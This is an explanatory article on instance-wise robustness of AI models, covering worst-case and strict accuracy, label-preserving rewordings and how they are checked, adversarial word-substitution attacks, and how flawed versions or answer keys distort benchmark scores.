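# Instance-wise robustness: whether an AI model keeps the right answer when an input changes but its correct answer does not

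## What instance-wise robustness is and why average accuracy misses it

An AI model has instance-wise robustness on a single question if it answers correctly and keeps answering correctly when the wording, spelling or layout changes in ways that don't affect the correct answer. Researchers test for it by asking a model the same question in several forms and giving the whole set one score. Most benchmarks instead include each question only once and average accuracy over all the questions. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of language models, calls this averaging an implicit assumption behind the word "accuracy" and warns that a high average can coexist with low accuracy for minority groups. A high average can also coexist with low accuracy across the different forms of a single question.

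The question "In what year did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" has the answer 1911. The answer is the same if the question is reworded as "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize twice; what was the year of the later award?" or if "year" in the original is mistyped as "yaer". Anyone who knows the answer to one version knows the answer to all three. A language model, which computes its reply from the exact text it receives, might return 1911 for the first two and 1903, the year of her first prize, for the misspelled one. A benchmark that contained only the original wording would record a correct answer and would not reveal the error.

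### Definitions

An *instance* is one test item, here the Curie question and its correct answer. The *label* is that answer, 1911. A *version* is any form of the instance, including the original. A *label-preserving change* is one that leaves the label correct.

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey of natural language processing by Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), distinguishes preserving the label from preserving the meaning. Adding a sentence about Pierre Curie's birthplace changes the content of the text, but the label stays 1911. Replacing "second" with "first" is a much smaller edit, but it changes the label to 1903, so a good model should change its answer. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* tests both abilities, which it calls invariance (the answer should stay the same) and equivariance (the answer should change). Instance-wise robustness concerns only invariance.

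The *perturbation set* of an instance x, written S(x), contains every version that a test counts as admissible. With f for the model, y for the label and N for the number of instances, *worst-case accuracy* is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i]$$

The term 1[f(x′) = y] equals 1 if the model answers version x′ correctly and 0 if it does not. The minimum over S(x) is therefore 1 if the model gets every version right and 0 if it gets any wrong. The sum counts the instances whose minimum is 1, and dividing by N gives their share of all instances. Learning theorists write the same quantity in terms of error. For example, *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) models adversarial robustness by replacing the ordinary error at a point with the maximum error over a predefined set of its perturbations.

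Worst-case accuracy is meaningful only once the perturbation set S(x) is specified. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) gives an example from the classification of film reviews. Suppose a model classifies "the movie was good" correctly under every substitution of one word for another, including "the film was good" and "the film was nice". It could still misclassify "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses much the same opinion but which word-by-word substitution is unlikely to reach. A perfect score on a narrow perturbation set therefore doesn't rule out failure just outside it.

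For text, the set of versions is also usually too large to test in full, so testers try some of them and report *strict accuracy*, the share of instances that the model answers correctly in every version tried. Testing the rest could lower this share but not raise it, so strict accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

The classical definition of robustness at a point, which La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also set out, requires the output to stay the same, so that f(x) = f(x′) for every admissible x′. A model that wrongly answers 1903 to every version of the Curie question meets this requirement, called *consistency*. Worst-case accuracy compares each answer with the label, so a consistent error still counts as an error.

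### Ten questions and two models

Suppose a test has ten questions with five versions each, for fifty prompts in all. Model A correctly answers all five versions of eight questions and no version of the other two. Model B correctly answers four of the five versions of every question.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Average accuracy over versions | 80% | 80% |
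| Strict accuracy | 80% | 0% |
| Share of questions with at least one correct version | 80% | 100% |

The two models have the same average accuracy, but A answers eight questions correctly whatever the wording, while B answers none that reliably. The last row favours B, which can produce the right answer to every question, whereas A seems to lack the answers to two. An engineer would probably treat these as different faults, since A is missing some knowledge and B doesn't consistently use what it has.

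A would score 80% on a conventional benchmark, which uses only the original wording. B's score would depend on how many of the ten questions it fails in their original wording. It would score 80% if it fails two, 100% if it fails none, and 0% if it fails all ten.

Average accuracy only loosely limits strict accuracy. If each question has k versions and the average accuracy is a, strict accuracy is at most a and at least 1 − k(1 − a), or zero if that expression is negative. The lower bound depends on k because one wrong version is enough to remove a question from the strict count, so strict accuracy is lowest when the errors are spread across as many questions as possible. With five versions per question and an average of 95%, strict accuracy can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. With twenty versions and the same average, it can be anywhere from zero to 95%.

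Comparing a model's average accuracy on the original questions with its average on reworded versions can still hide failures of robustness, because gains and losses cancel out. If rewording causes the model to miss a hundred questions it had answered correctly and to correctly answer a hundred others it had missed, its average accuracy stays the same.

Real models can keep the same average accuracy when questions are reworded, even as their results on individual questions change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave paraphrased questions to 13 language models, with random sampling switched off so that chance variation would not be mistaken for an effect of wording. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 79.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems in their original wording. It also scored 79.2% when the researchers took its most frequent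 result across the versions of each problem, but the two results differed on 9.7% of the problems. Faghih and colleagues attribute such steady totals to offsetting errors, in which rewording makes some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct.

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) studied four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions produced no detectable change in any system's accuracy, but between 8% and 23% of the items received a different answer. Some of those changes were presumably from one wrong option to another, so these percentages don't measure how often a correct answer was lost. The changes would still concern a pathologist, because the systems gave different readings of the same slide when only the wording of the question changed.

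### Local robustness and robustness to new data

"Robustness" has a second common meaning. In the general scheme that Wang and colleagues start from, a model is trained on data from one distribution and robustness is its average accuracy on data from another. The new data may, for example, come from a different dialect, period or collection of texts. Their survey cites a project that built four new test sets for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and found that most question-answering systems failed to generalise to them.

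Such a test compares averages between datasets. The new questions are not versions of the old ones, so the test can't show whether the model kept its answer to a particular question. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the new material may be harder, or the model may have learned patterns that hold only in the old material. Instance-wise robustness is *local*, meaning that it concerns how the model behaves on small variations of each input that have the same correct answer.

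The scheme of Wang and colleagues also covers datasets that researchers make by perturbing existing questions. Each perturbed question is paired with an original, but researchers can ignore that pairing. If a team rewrites a whole benchmark, runs the model on the rewritten copy and publishes only the new total, it has again compared two averages. The test is instance-wise only if the team scores the versions of each question together.

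Good results on one kind of robustness are weak evidence about the other. Wang and colleagues cite 2020 work on image classifiers in which robustness to artificial changes brought little or no improvement on naturally occurring new data. They consider the question underexplored for text. Testing local robustness requires only the instance and a list of changes. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* chose local robustness partly because testing on new distributions requires labelled domains and information about each model's training data, which developers often do not disclose.

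### Two origins

Part of the idea comes from software engineering, where testers often cannot readily determine a program's correct output. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking relations between outputs instead. One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network whose links run both ways. In a large network, it is impractical to confirm that a returned path is the shortest. But the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the endpoints, run the program again and compare the results. If the distances differ, the program has a fault. If they match, both may still be wrong, so this sort of test establishes consistency but not correctness. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) applies the method to language-model agents, which work through a task in several steps,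 and finds that ranking them by raw performance gives a substantially different order from ranking them by stability.

The worst-case view comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make it assign a chosen wrong class. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and every image they tried. In one demonstration, the network classified altered versions of randomly chosen, different pictures all as an ostrich. They named the altered images "adversarial examples". Many of these also fooled networks that had a different design or had learned from different images, so the fault was not specific to one training run. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded that even classifiers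 with excellent test scores are not learning the concepts that determine the correct label.

This experiment cannot be repeated exactly with text. As Wang and colleagues note, a reader can nearly always see that a word has changed, so the change must preserve the meaning, or at least the label, rather than be invisible. Pixels also vary almost continuously while words do not, so searching for the worst version is a different kind of problem.

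### When the worst version matters

Average accuracy over versions is the right forecast for somebody who asks a question once, in whatever words come to mind, provided that the tested versions resemble the way people really write. Models A and B would serve that person equally well. Image research draws a similar distinction. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) contrasts adversarial robustness, which requires the prediction to stay the same under every perturbation within a fixed budget, with probabilistic robustness, the chance that it stays the same under a random perturbation. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) tests image models on common disturbances and deliberately leaves out worst-case ones.

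People's wording isn't random, though. Faghih and colleagues point out that phrasing varies with language proficiency, cultural background and dialect. If a model fails on a construction that second-language speakers favour, the same people will encounter the failure repeatedly, even though it barely lowers the average accuracy over all versions.

Average accuracy can also mislead when a model has many users, depending on how harm adds up. Suppose one wording in a thousand makes a model fail on some request. If a hundred people each choose a wording independently, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them hits a failure; with five thousand people, the chance exceeds 99%. If each failure is a small nuisance to one person, the average is still enough, because the expected number of failures is the number of users times the failure rate. But if a single failure does the damage, as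 with an assistant that must never pay an invoice without approval, an average accuracy of 99.9% is close to irrelevant, because what matters is whether somebody will eventually send a wording that makes the model fail.

An attacker can search for changes that cause errors instead of relying on random ones. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two kinds of change on a small network for handwritten digits that made 1.64% errors on its test set. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, caused no errors on the training images, and noise three times as strong caused 5% errors. Distortions computed for that network, with an average size of only 0.058, made it misclassify every training image.

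## Which changes leave the correct answer unchanged, and how this is checked

Every measure of instance-wise robustness assumes that all versions of a question have the same correct answer. If a rewording accidentally changes that answer, a model that answers the new version correctly is marked wrong, while one that repeats the original answer is marked right. Testers therefore need to know which changes preserve the correct answer and have a way to check each altered text.

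### Kinds of change

No kind of change preserves the correct answer in every task. The table gives an example of each common kind and a case in which that kind would alter the correct answer.

| Kind of change | Example that keeps the answer | Case that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and casing | "The professor" becomes "The pRoFeSsOr" | "US" becomes "us" |
| Typing error | "Prime Minister" becomes "Prime Monister" | "causal" becomes "casual" |
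| Synonym | "purchase" becomes "buy" | "suspect" becomes "doubt" |
| Paraphrase | "How many miles did Lynn run?" becomes "Lynn run how many miles?" | "at least four miles" becomes "four miles" |
| Reordered answer options | "Paris" moves from option A to option C | Another option reads "both A and B" |
| Irrelevant added text | A web address follows the question | The task is to judge whether two texts mean the same |
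| Renamed variables | `total(prices)` becomes `total(v1)` | Code elsewhere still uses the old name |
| Small image distortion | A photograph of a dog tilts by two degrees | A handwritten 6 turns by 180 degrees and becomes a 9 |

The misspelled minister example comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021), which used programs to imitate ordinary typing mistakes. When a program deletes a letter, it keeps the first and last letters of the word, and when it replaces a letter, it uses one from a neighbouring key. These rules keep most words recognisable, but a slip can still produce a different word.

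Synonyms are riskier, because two words can be interchangeable in one sentence but not in another. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) list "doubt" as a synonym of "suspect" in *FLUKE*, a testing framework organised by levels of language from spelling to dialect. But "I suspect that he lied" and "I doubt that he lied" have nearly opposite meanings. The question about Lynn, also from *FLUKE*, is in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. The researchers kept it because the mathematical problem had not changed.

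Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question doesn't change which option is correct, but it can change that option's letter, so the scoring program must update the answer key. If the key still lists A after "Paris" has moved from A to C, the program will mark the correct answer wrong.

Adding text leaves the correct answer unchanged if the text has no bearing on the question. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built the AdvGLUE benchmark by altering items from GLUE, a widely used set of language-understanding tasks. Their additions include random web addresses and tautologies such as "and true is true". They did not use these additions on the GLUE task of judging whether two questions are equivalent, because the extra words might make the questions differ. A harder kind of addition looks relevant. After "What day was the Super Bowl played on?", a sentence about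 the date of the invented "Champ Bowl" shares words with the question and resembles an answer, but doesn't answer it.

CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, gives testers a set procedure for applying such changes. The tester lists the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation or the order of events, and writes templates that generate many cases for each. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the correct answer and counts a failure whenever the model's prediction changes. This saves work because it needs no answer key, but like metamorphic testing, it measures only consistency. Otmakhova and colleagues object that developers must devise their own tests and may overlook those their model would fail, and that templates limit the variety of the text.

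### Changes that alter the answer on purpose

If "Ana has 3 apples and buys 4 more" is changed so that Ana starts with 5 apples, the correct total rises from 7 to 9. If T is the change and y(x) is the correct answer to x, a label-preserving change satisfies y(T(x)) = y(x), but this one satisfies y(T(x)) = y(x) + 2. The new question therefore doesn't belong in the perturbation set S(x). Changes of this kind are useful for testing equivariance, because a program can write the new question and compute its answer at the same time.

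Adding a small word can change the correct answer, just as changing a number can. One problem that Otmakhova and colleagues altered describes a class of 12 boys and 12 girls in which a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on the varsity team. It asks how many students are not on the team. Four girls and three boys are on it, so the answer is 17. Inserting "not" before "on varsity" in the premise makes those seven the students who are not on the team, so the answer becomes 7.

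In ordinary prose, negating a text does not reliably change its label. When Otmakhova and colleagues had people relabel negated texts, the label changed for 53% of film-review sentences and 41% of dialogues in a contradiction-detection task. The negations included "seldom afraid" and "not unafraid" as well as "not afraid", which presumably explains part of this result. A tester who assumed that negation always reverses a review's label would have mislabelled nearly half of the film-review sentences.

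Contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues introduced in 2020, use small edits made by hand, typically to change the label. Replacing "second" with "first" in the Curie question is such an edit. A model that answers 1911 both times has probably associated questions about the year Curie won a Nobel Prize with 1911 and ignored the word that identifies which prize. A model can do well on label-changing or label-preserving edits alone for bad reasons. For example, a model that never changes its answer passes every invariance test. In their survey of robustness, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of edit.

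A change that preserves the meaning of a text can still change its correct label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine the task of sorting passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but may change the correct answer.

### Same answer, harder question

The product of 17 and 24 is 408 whether the numbers are written in digits or Roman numerals, but most people would make more mistakes with XVII times XXIV. If a model does worse on the Roman version, its score reflects the added difficulty of reading the numerals as well as any sensitivity to form. Long distracting passages and dialects that a reader rarely sees cause the same problem.

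Otmakhova and colleagues rejected one altered instruction because it was much harder to obey than the original, although it was fluent and added a conjunction as requested. The original told the model to write without capital letters, and the new one also forbade punctuation. Changes can also make an item easier. When the same researchers replaced names in a task that asks models to find people, places and organisations, names from outside the English-speaking world improved the models' performance more often than they worsened it.

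Testing people on the same versions would show how much of the difficulty they share with models. AdvGLUE reports human accuracy averaging between 85% and 92% over its five tasks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Wang and colleagues first removed every item on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed, then compared one randomly chosen annotator with the majority vote. A random annotator was therefore bound to match the majority on about 80% or more of the remaining items.

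Whether a change makes a question harder does not matter for worst-case accuracy, since a wrong answer to any valid version counts as a failure. It does matter for explaining the failure. A model that fails only on Roman numerals needs more training on them, but the fault is less obvious when a model fails because "buy" replaces "purchase".

### Checking an altered text

The easiest check is to limit how much of the text may change. AdvGLUE lets word-level edits change at most 15% of the words. Otmakhova and colleagues discarded texts that had changed more than expected, as measured by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. But a small edit can still change the meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's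 day?" This changes one word in eight, or 12.5%, so it would pass the 15% limit. The same limit would reject most good paraphrases, because a good paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original.

A second kind of filter compares meanings numerically. A model called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and the program computes the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

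$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that the encoder places the texts close together. Encoders learn largely from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in much the same contexts. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that "good" and "bad" often lie near each other. Swapping them in a film review can therefore reverse the correct label while the similarity score stays high. Some tools add a dictionary of antonyms or use vectors given extra training to push opposites apart. The tester must still choose a threshold, and people's judgements are the only sound basis for it.

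An entailment check tests whether one text follows from another. "Rex is a spaniel" entails "Rex is a dog", but the reverse doesn't hold, so replacing the first sentence with the second loses information. Testers therefore keep a changed text only if it and the original entail each other. Questions are neither true nor false, so testers can first combine each one with its answer to make a statement.

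Two-way entailment tests whether two texts mean the same thing, not whether they have the same correct answer. It rejects an added distracting sentence that leaves the answer unchanged, because the original text doesn't entail the addition, and it accepts "wherefore" for "why" even when the correct answer depends on the period of the language. The classifiers that judge entailment also make the kind of mistakes that robustness tests are designed to find. DeBERTa, the model with the highest average score on AdvGLUE in 2021, scored about 91% on a standard entailment task and between 52% and 58% on the AdvGLUE versions of it. Those versions had already fooled similar models, so an entailment check would do better on ordinary paraphrases, but it can't serve as an independent authority on whether a change preserves meaning.

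A tester can also use a large language model as a judge, giving it the original question, the altered one and the answer, and asking whether the answer is still correct. This checks the label directly and works even when the change adds distractors. However, the judge may misread the same sentences as the model under test. The tester could instead have the judge solve each version and keep only those it gets right, but this discards the versions that language models find hard, so strict accuracy on the rest will be too high.

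Otmakhova and colleagues had GPT-4o make controlled edits and asked people whether each edit followed the instructions and read fluently. People accepted 93% of the changes to a casual style and 86% of the rewrites into dialect, but only 50% of the edits that replaced a simple word with one containing a prefix or suffix. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may do better. These percentages measure the quality of the edits, not how many changed the label.

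To check whether the altered items kept their original labels, Otmakhova and colleagues ran a second round of annotation on the classification tasks. Annotators answered each altered item without seeing its original label, and the researchers compared the majority answer with that label. Annotators could also choose "not sure" or, for film reviews, "neutral", which let the researchers remove items with no clear answer. In practice, people who can answer "not sure" substitute for the ideal judge, or oracle, described by La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, which solves every valid input and rejects every invalid one.

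That option matters because an edit can leave a question with no definite answer. One problem asked for the number of blue birds in some trees, and the correct answer was 32. Asked to insert an invented word, GPT-4o changed the last three "blue birds" to "sprat birds". This made the answer either 29 or 32, depending on whether sprat birds are blue. Otmakhova and colleagues, who checked the mathematical problems themselves, discarded the problem.

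Human checking is slow and expensive. Otmakhova and colleagues spent 7,233 euros on annotation for four classification tasks with about 1,700 versions each. Moradi and Samwald needed about a minute to check each text, and they stopped at 200 usable samples per dataset for the edits most likely to change the meaning. Human checkers also miss changes in meaning. One AdvGLUE item replaces "influenced" with "infected" in a question about which strangers have most affected your life, but the result is still labeled equivalent to a question about influence.

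A program can check some changes automatically. If a transformation has an inverse, the program applies the transformation, then the inverse, and checks that the result matches the original character by character. Shuffling answer options passes this check if the program stores the new order, and so does replacing each variable name with a unique new one. Converting everything to lower case fails because the result doesn't show which letters were capitals. For renamed code, the tester can also run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

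A reversible transformation loses no information, but it can still change the correct answer. Swapping every "first" with "second", for example, is reversible but changes the answer to the Curie question. The tester needs a separate reason why the change is irrelevant, such as that a program's output doesn't depend on its variable names, or that the prompt tells the model how to decode the text. A reversible scramble may also be far harder to read than the original.

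### How often "safe" changes were not safe

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers published several automatic attacks that replaced words with supposed synonyms until a classifier made a mistake. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced one, later known as GeneticAttack, and reported a study in which people found the altered texts similar to the originals and classified them correctly. A later attack, TextFooler, had a higher success rate.

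Morris and colleagues ran both attacks on 1,000 examples from each dataset they used, then asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4 ("agree"). They suspected that earlier studies had obtained better results by asking about "similarity", since two sentences that differ in one word look similar even when that word matters. The two findings on GeneticAttack can both be true, because a review can lose much of its meaning and remain recognisably positive. But the correct label was sometimes in doubt too. TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" and counted the model's switch from positive to negative as an error, though many readers would also call the new version negative.

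The researchers then rebuilt TextFooler with stricter filters, using human ratings to choose the thresholds. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement, where TextFooler had accepted 0.5, and at least 0.98 between the original and altered sentences. They also added a grammar checker. Average ratings rose to about 4 on the three datasets that people rated. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT, a Google language model from 2018, fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

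Invalid examples account for at most that drop, because a strict filter also rejects acceptable substitutions. Still, the thresholds explain much of the earlier success. On a dataset of short film reviews, the strict attack succeeded 10.6% of the time. The rate rose to 52.9% without the word filter and 28.7% without the sentence filter, but barely changed without the grammar checker. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same filters, GeneticAttack's succeeded more often than TextFooler's. TextFooler had appeared stronger in earlier comparisons because of loose filters.

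AdvGLUE applied human checking on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues used 14 attack methods and sent the output of the automatic ones through several filters. An altered text had to cause errors in all three models used for the attacks and stay close to the original. Five trained annotators then labelled each remaining text, which was kept if at least four of them gave it the original label.

About 90% of the texts failed at some stage. The paper's abstract attributes this to changes of meaning and to texts that mislead people, but the paper's breakdown shows that 60% to 80% dropped out because they failed to fool all three models or changed too many words. A text that fools only one model may still be valid. Of the texts that reached the annotators, 30% to 40% failed for lack of agreement and another 20% to 30% because the agreed label had changed, so 50% to 70% of the texts that people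 read were bad.

In AdvGLUE, typing errors were the changes that most often left the correct answer unchanged, and Moradi and Samwald found a similar pattern with random changes. They showed 20 people altered texts beside the originals. For typing errors, repeated words and changes of verb form, people judged that 94% of the texts were understandable and kept their meaning. For deletions, synonyms, negation and shuffled words, they judged that 39% still made sense and kept the original label, 12% needed a new label and 49% no longer made sense. Seeing the originals probably helped people understand the altered texts, so even the 94% may be too high.

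These attacks date from before the spread of large language models, which write much better paraphrases than a search through a list of synonyms, so the old percentages don't apply to a modern test. They do show that even when a type of change is thought to leave the correct answer unchanged, testers still need to read a sample of the results to check.

### Models that ignore changes that matter

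A model can also fail by keeping its answer when the correct answer has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied this error in image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They distinguish *sensitivity* examples, in which a small change alters the model's output but not the correct label, from *invariance* examples, in which a small change alters the correct label but not the model's output. In one invariance example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but classifiers that are too insensitive still classify it as a 3.

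To make such images automatically, the researchers took a digit and found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then copied the differences onto the original digit, though for one type of attack they copied only the groups of pixels that mattered most. People labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if more than 70% agreed on a new digit.

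One of the tested classifiers was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct original label for 87% of the test images under any change of at most 0.4 to each pixel. The guarantee held, but some images within that limit showed a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images that the automatic method produced within the limit, and on 12% of those that the researchers made by hand, which is about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The classifiers that were more robust to small changes disagreed with people more often.

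The cause is the way the test defined a small change. For an image x with label y, let O be the label that people would give and ⊥ the verdict that an image shows no digit. The smallest change that produces another digit has size

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

If a model is trained to ignore all changes up to some size ε below ε\*, it may still fail on larger changes that leave the digit intact. If ε is above ε\*, the model learns to ignore some changes that alter the correct answer. No single limit can avoid both errors when some changes that preserve the answer are larger than some that alter it.

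Tramèr and colleagues also prove that no simple measure of distance will solve this. If a measure always placed texts or images with the same label closer together than ones with different labels, anyone could classify a new input perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example. Constructing the measure is therefore as hard as solving the task itself. This applies to any similarity score, including the word counts and cosines used to filter altered text, so such a filter will always let through some bad versions or reject some good ones.

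The experiments used only handwritten digits, because in 2020 recognising them was the only image task on which models were substantially robust to such changes. Language models make a comparable mistake with negation. Otmakhova and colleagues counted how often changing a school mathematics problem turned a correct answer into an incorrect one or the reverse. For GPT-5, the rate averaged 1.6% across all kinds of change but was 7% for negation. For Llama 3.1, an older Meta model, the figures were 5.5% and 18%. The researchers attribute these failures to memorisation, with the model following the logic of the familiar problem and overlooking the new condition.

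### How bad versions and wrong answer keys distort the scores

A few bad versions barely affect average accuracy but can ruin strict accuracy. Suppose that each rewording has a 3% chance of changing the answer, independently of the others. The chance that all ten rewordings in a set are sound is 0.97 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 74%. The other 26% of sets contain at least one bad version. In general, with k rewordings and an error rate p, the share of affected sets is

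$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Rewordings that change the answer | Sets of 5 affected | Sets of 10 affected | Sets of 20 affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 6% | 27% | 46% | 71% |

If 3% of rewordings fail to preserve the correct answer, a perfect model that answers each version as worded would score 97% on average over ten rewordings but only 74% on strict accuracy. The missing 26 points would look like a serious lack of robustness. The 6% rate in the last row matters in practice because that share of supposedly safe changes failed in Moradi and Samwald's study.

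This result depends on the assumption that errors are independent. The share of affected sets could be as low as 3% if the bad versions all came from a few questions, and would be 30% if no set contained more than one. Real errors probably cluster to some extent, because some questions are harder to paraphrase than others.

Bad versions also favour the wrong models. A model that ignores the rewording and repeats its original answer gets full marks on them, while a model that takes the rewording into account loses credit for the instance. Testers sometimes save effort by inspecting only the versions that a model failed. This removes the unfair penalties but leaves the undeserved credit, so a thorough check must also include a sample of the versions that the model passed.

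Wrong answer keys cause a different problem: they make real failures hard to recognise. A perfect model fails every version of an instance whose key is wrong, so adding more versions doesn't lower its score further. If 3% of keys are wrong and every rewording preserves the correct answer, the perfect model scores 97% on both average and strict accuracy. Once models approach that limit, researchers can easily dismiss the remaining errors as noise in the benchmark.

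Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found that benchmark errors were pervasive and concealed unreliable behaviour. They revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove as many wrong labels and ambiguous questions as they could, and called the results platinum benchmarks. On these, the leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school word problems, and their failures followed previously unidentified patterns.

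Removing ambiguous questions is especially useful before anyone writes new versions. If a question has two reasonable readings, different wordings may favour different readings. A competent model would then have good reason to change its answer, but the test would count the change as a robustness failure.

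## How one instance is scored and how the scores are combined

After checking the versions and the answer key, a tester records the model's results in a grid. Each row is an instance, each column is one of its versions, and each cell holds 1 if the model answered that version correctly and 0 if it did not. The common scores all reduce this grid to one number, but they differ in which cells they use and the order in which they combine them.

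### Five kinds of accuracy

Let cᵢⱼ be the cell for version j of instance i, with the original as version 1, and let kᵢ be the number of versions of that instance. Four of the accuracies are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{original} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{i1} \\
\text{average} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j=1}^{k_i} c_{ij} \\
\text{strict} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_j c_{ij} \\
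\text{best-case} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j c_{ij}
\end{aligned}$$

The fifth, majority-vote accuracy, is the share of instances for which "correct" is the most common result. Suppose a model answers the Curie question correctly in its original wording and in two of four rewordings. The question then adds 1 to the sum for original accuracy, 0.6 for average accuracy, 1 for majority-vote accuracy, 0 for strict accuracy and 1 for best-case accuracy.

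In every row of the grid, the lowest score is at most the mean, and the mean is at most the highest score. Averaging over the rows keeps this order, so strict accuracy is at most the average, and the average is at most best-case accuracy. Original accuracy also lies between strict and best-case accuracy, but it can be above or below the average. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, Faghih and colleagues measured 58.5% strict, 73.7% average, 85.7% best-case and 76.3% original accuracy on questions that invite popular misconceptions.

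Averaging within each instance first gives every instance equal weight, even though instances rarely have the same number of versions left after checking. Suppose a model correctly answers all ten remaining versions of an easy question but gets both remaining versions of a hard one wrong. Averaging within each question first gives a score of 50%. Pooling the twelve answers gives 83%, because the question that was easier to paraphrase counts five times as much.

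Majority-vote accuracy can be far from average accuracy. A model that gets three of five versions right on every question has an average accuracy of 60% and a majority-vote accuracy of 100%. If it gets only two of five right, its average accuracy is 40% and its majority-vote accuracy is 0%. Majority-vote accuracy also depends on how the tester categorizes answers. For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues used three categories: correct, incorrect and not attempted. With these categories, a question with four correct answers, three incorrect and three not attempted counts as correct because correct is the most common result, although the model answered only 40% of the versions correctly.

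Voting on results also differs from voting on answers. If the correct answer to a problem is 17 and a model returns 17, 17, 9, 12 and 15, the most common answer is right but the most common result is "incorrect". A deployed system can only vote on answers because it has no answer key.

Faghih and colleagues treat best-case accuracy as an estimate of what a model knows but can't always retrieve, because a model writing a free-form answer is very unlikely to be right by luck. This reasoning doesn't hold for multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses independently among four options on ten versions of a question has about a 94% chance of getting at least one right, so a high best-case accuracy on such questions may only reflect the number of tries.

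### Flips that cancel out

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, first in their original wording and then in one rewording each.

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right originally | 710 | 90 | 800 |
| Wrong originally | 85 | 115 | 200 |
| Total | 795 | 205 | 1,000 |

Accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 80% to 79.5%, but 175 answers (17.5%) flip, 90 from right to wrong and 85 from wrong to right. The flip share adds these losses and gains together, whereas the change in accuracy is the gains minus the losses. Judging from the two accuracies alone, with 800 answers right before and 795 right after, anywhere from 5 to 405 answers could have flipped.

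In *BECEL*, a consistency benchmark, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022) illustrate the same effect with ten items, each in two forms. A model gets two items wrong in one form and a different two wrong in the other, so it scores 80% both times, but its answers disagree on 40% of the items. They conclude that consistency needs its own measure and define inconsistency as the share of items whose two predictions differ.

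The two *conditional flip rates* separate the directions:

$$\text{loss rate}=\frac{\text{right, then wrong}}{\text{right originally}}\qquad \text{gain rate}=\frac{\text{wrong, then right}}{\text{wrong originally}}$$

In the example, the loss rate is 90/800, or 11.25%, and the gain rate is 85/200, or 42.5%. The gain rate is much higher only because far fewer questions were wrong to begin with. When a model makes almost no errors, the gain rate is close to meaningless. Faghih and colleagues report a gain rate of 100% for a small reasoning model on competition mathematics, but that model had missed only one of the 135 problems as originally worded.

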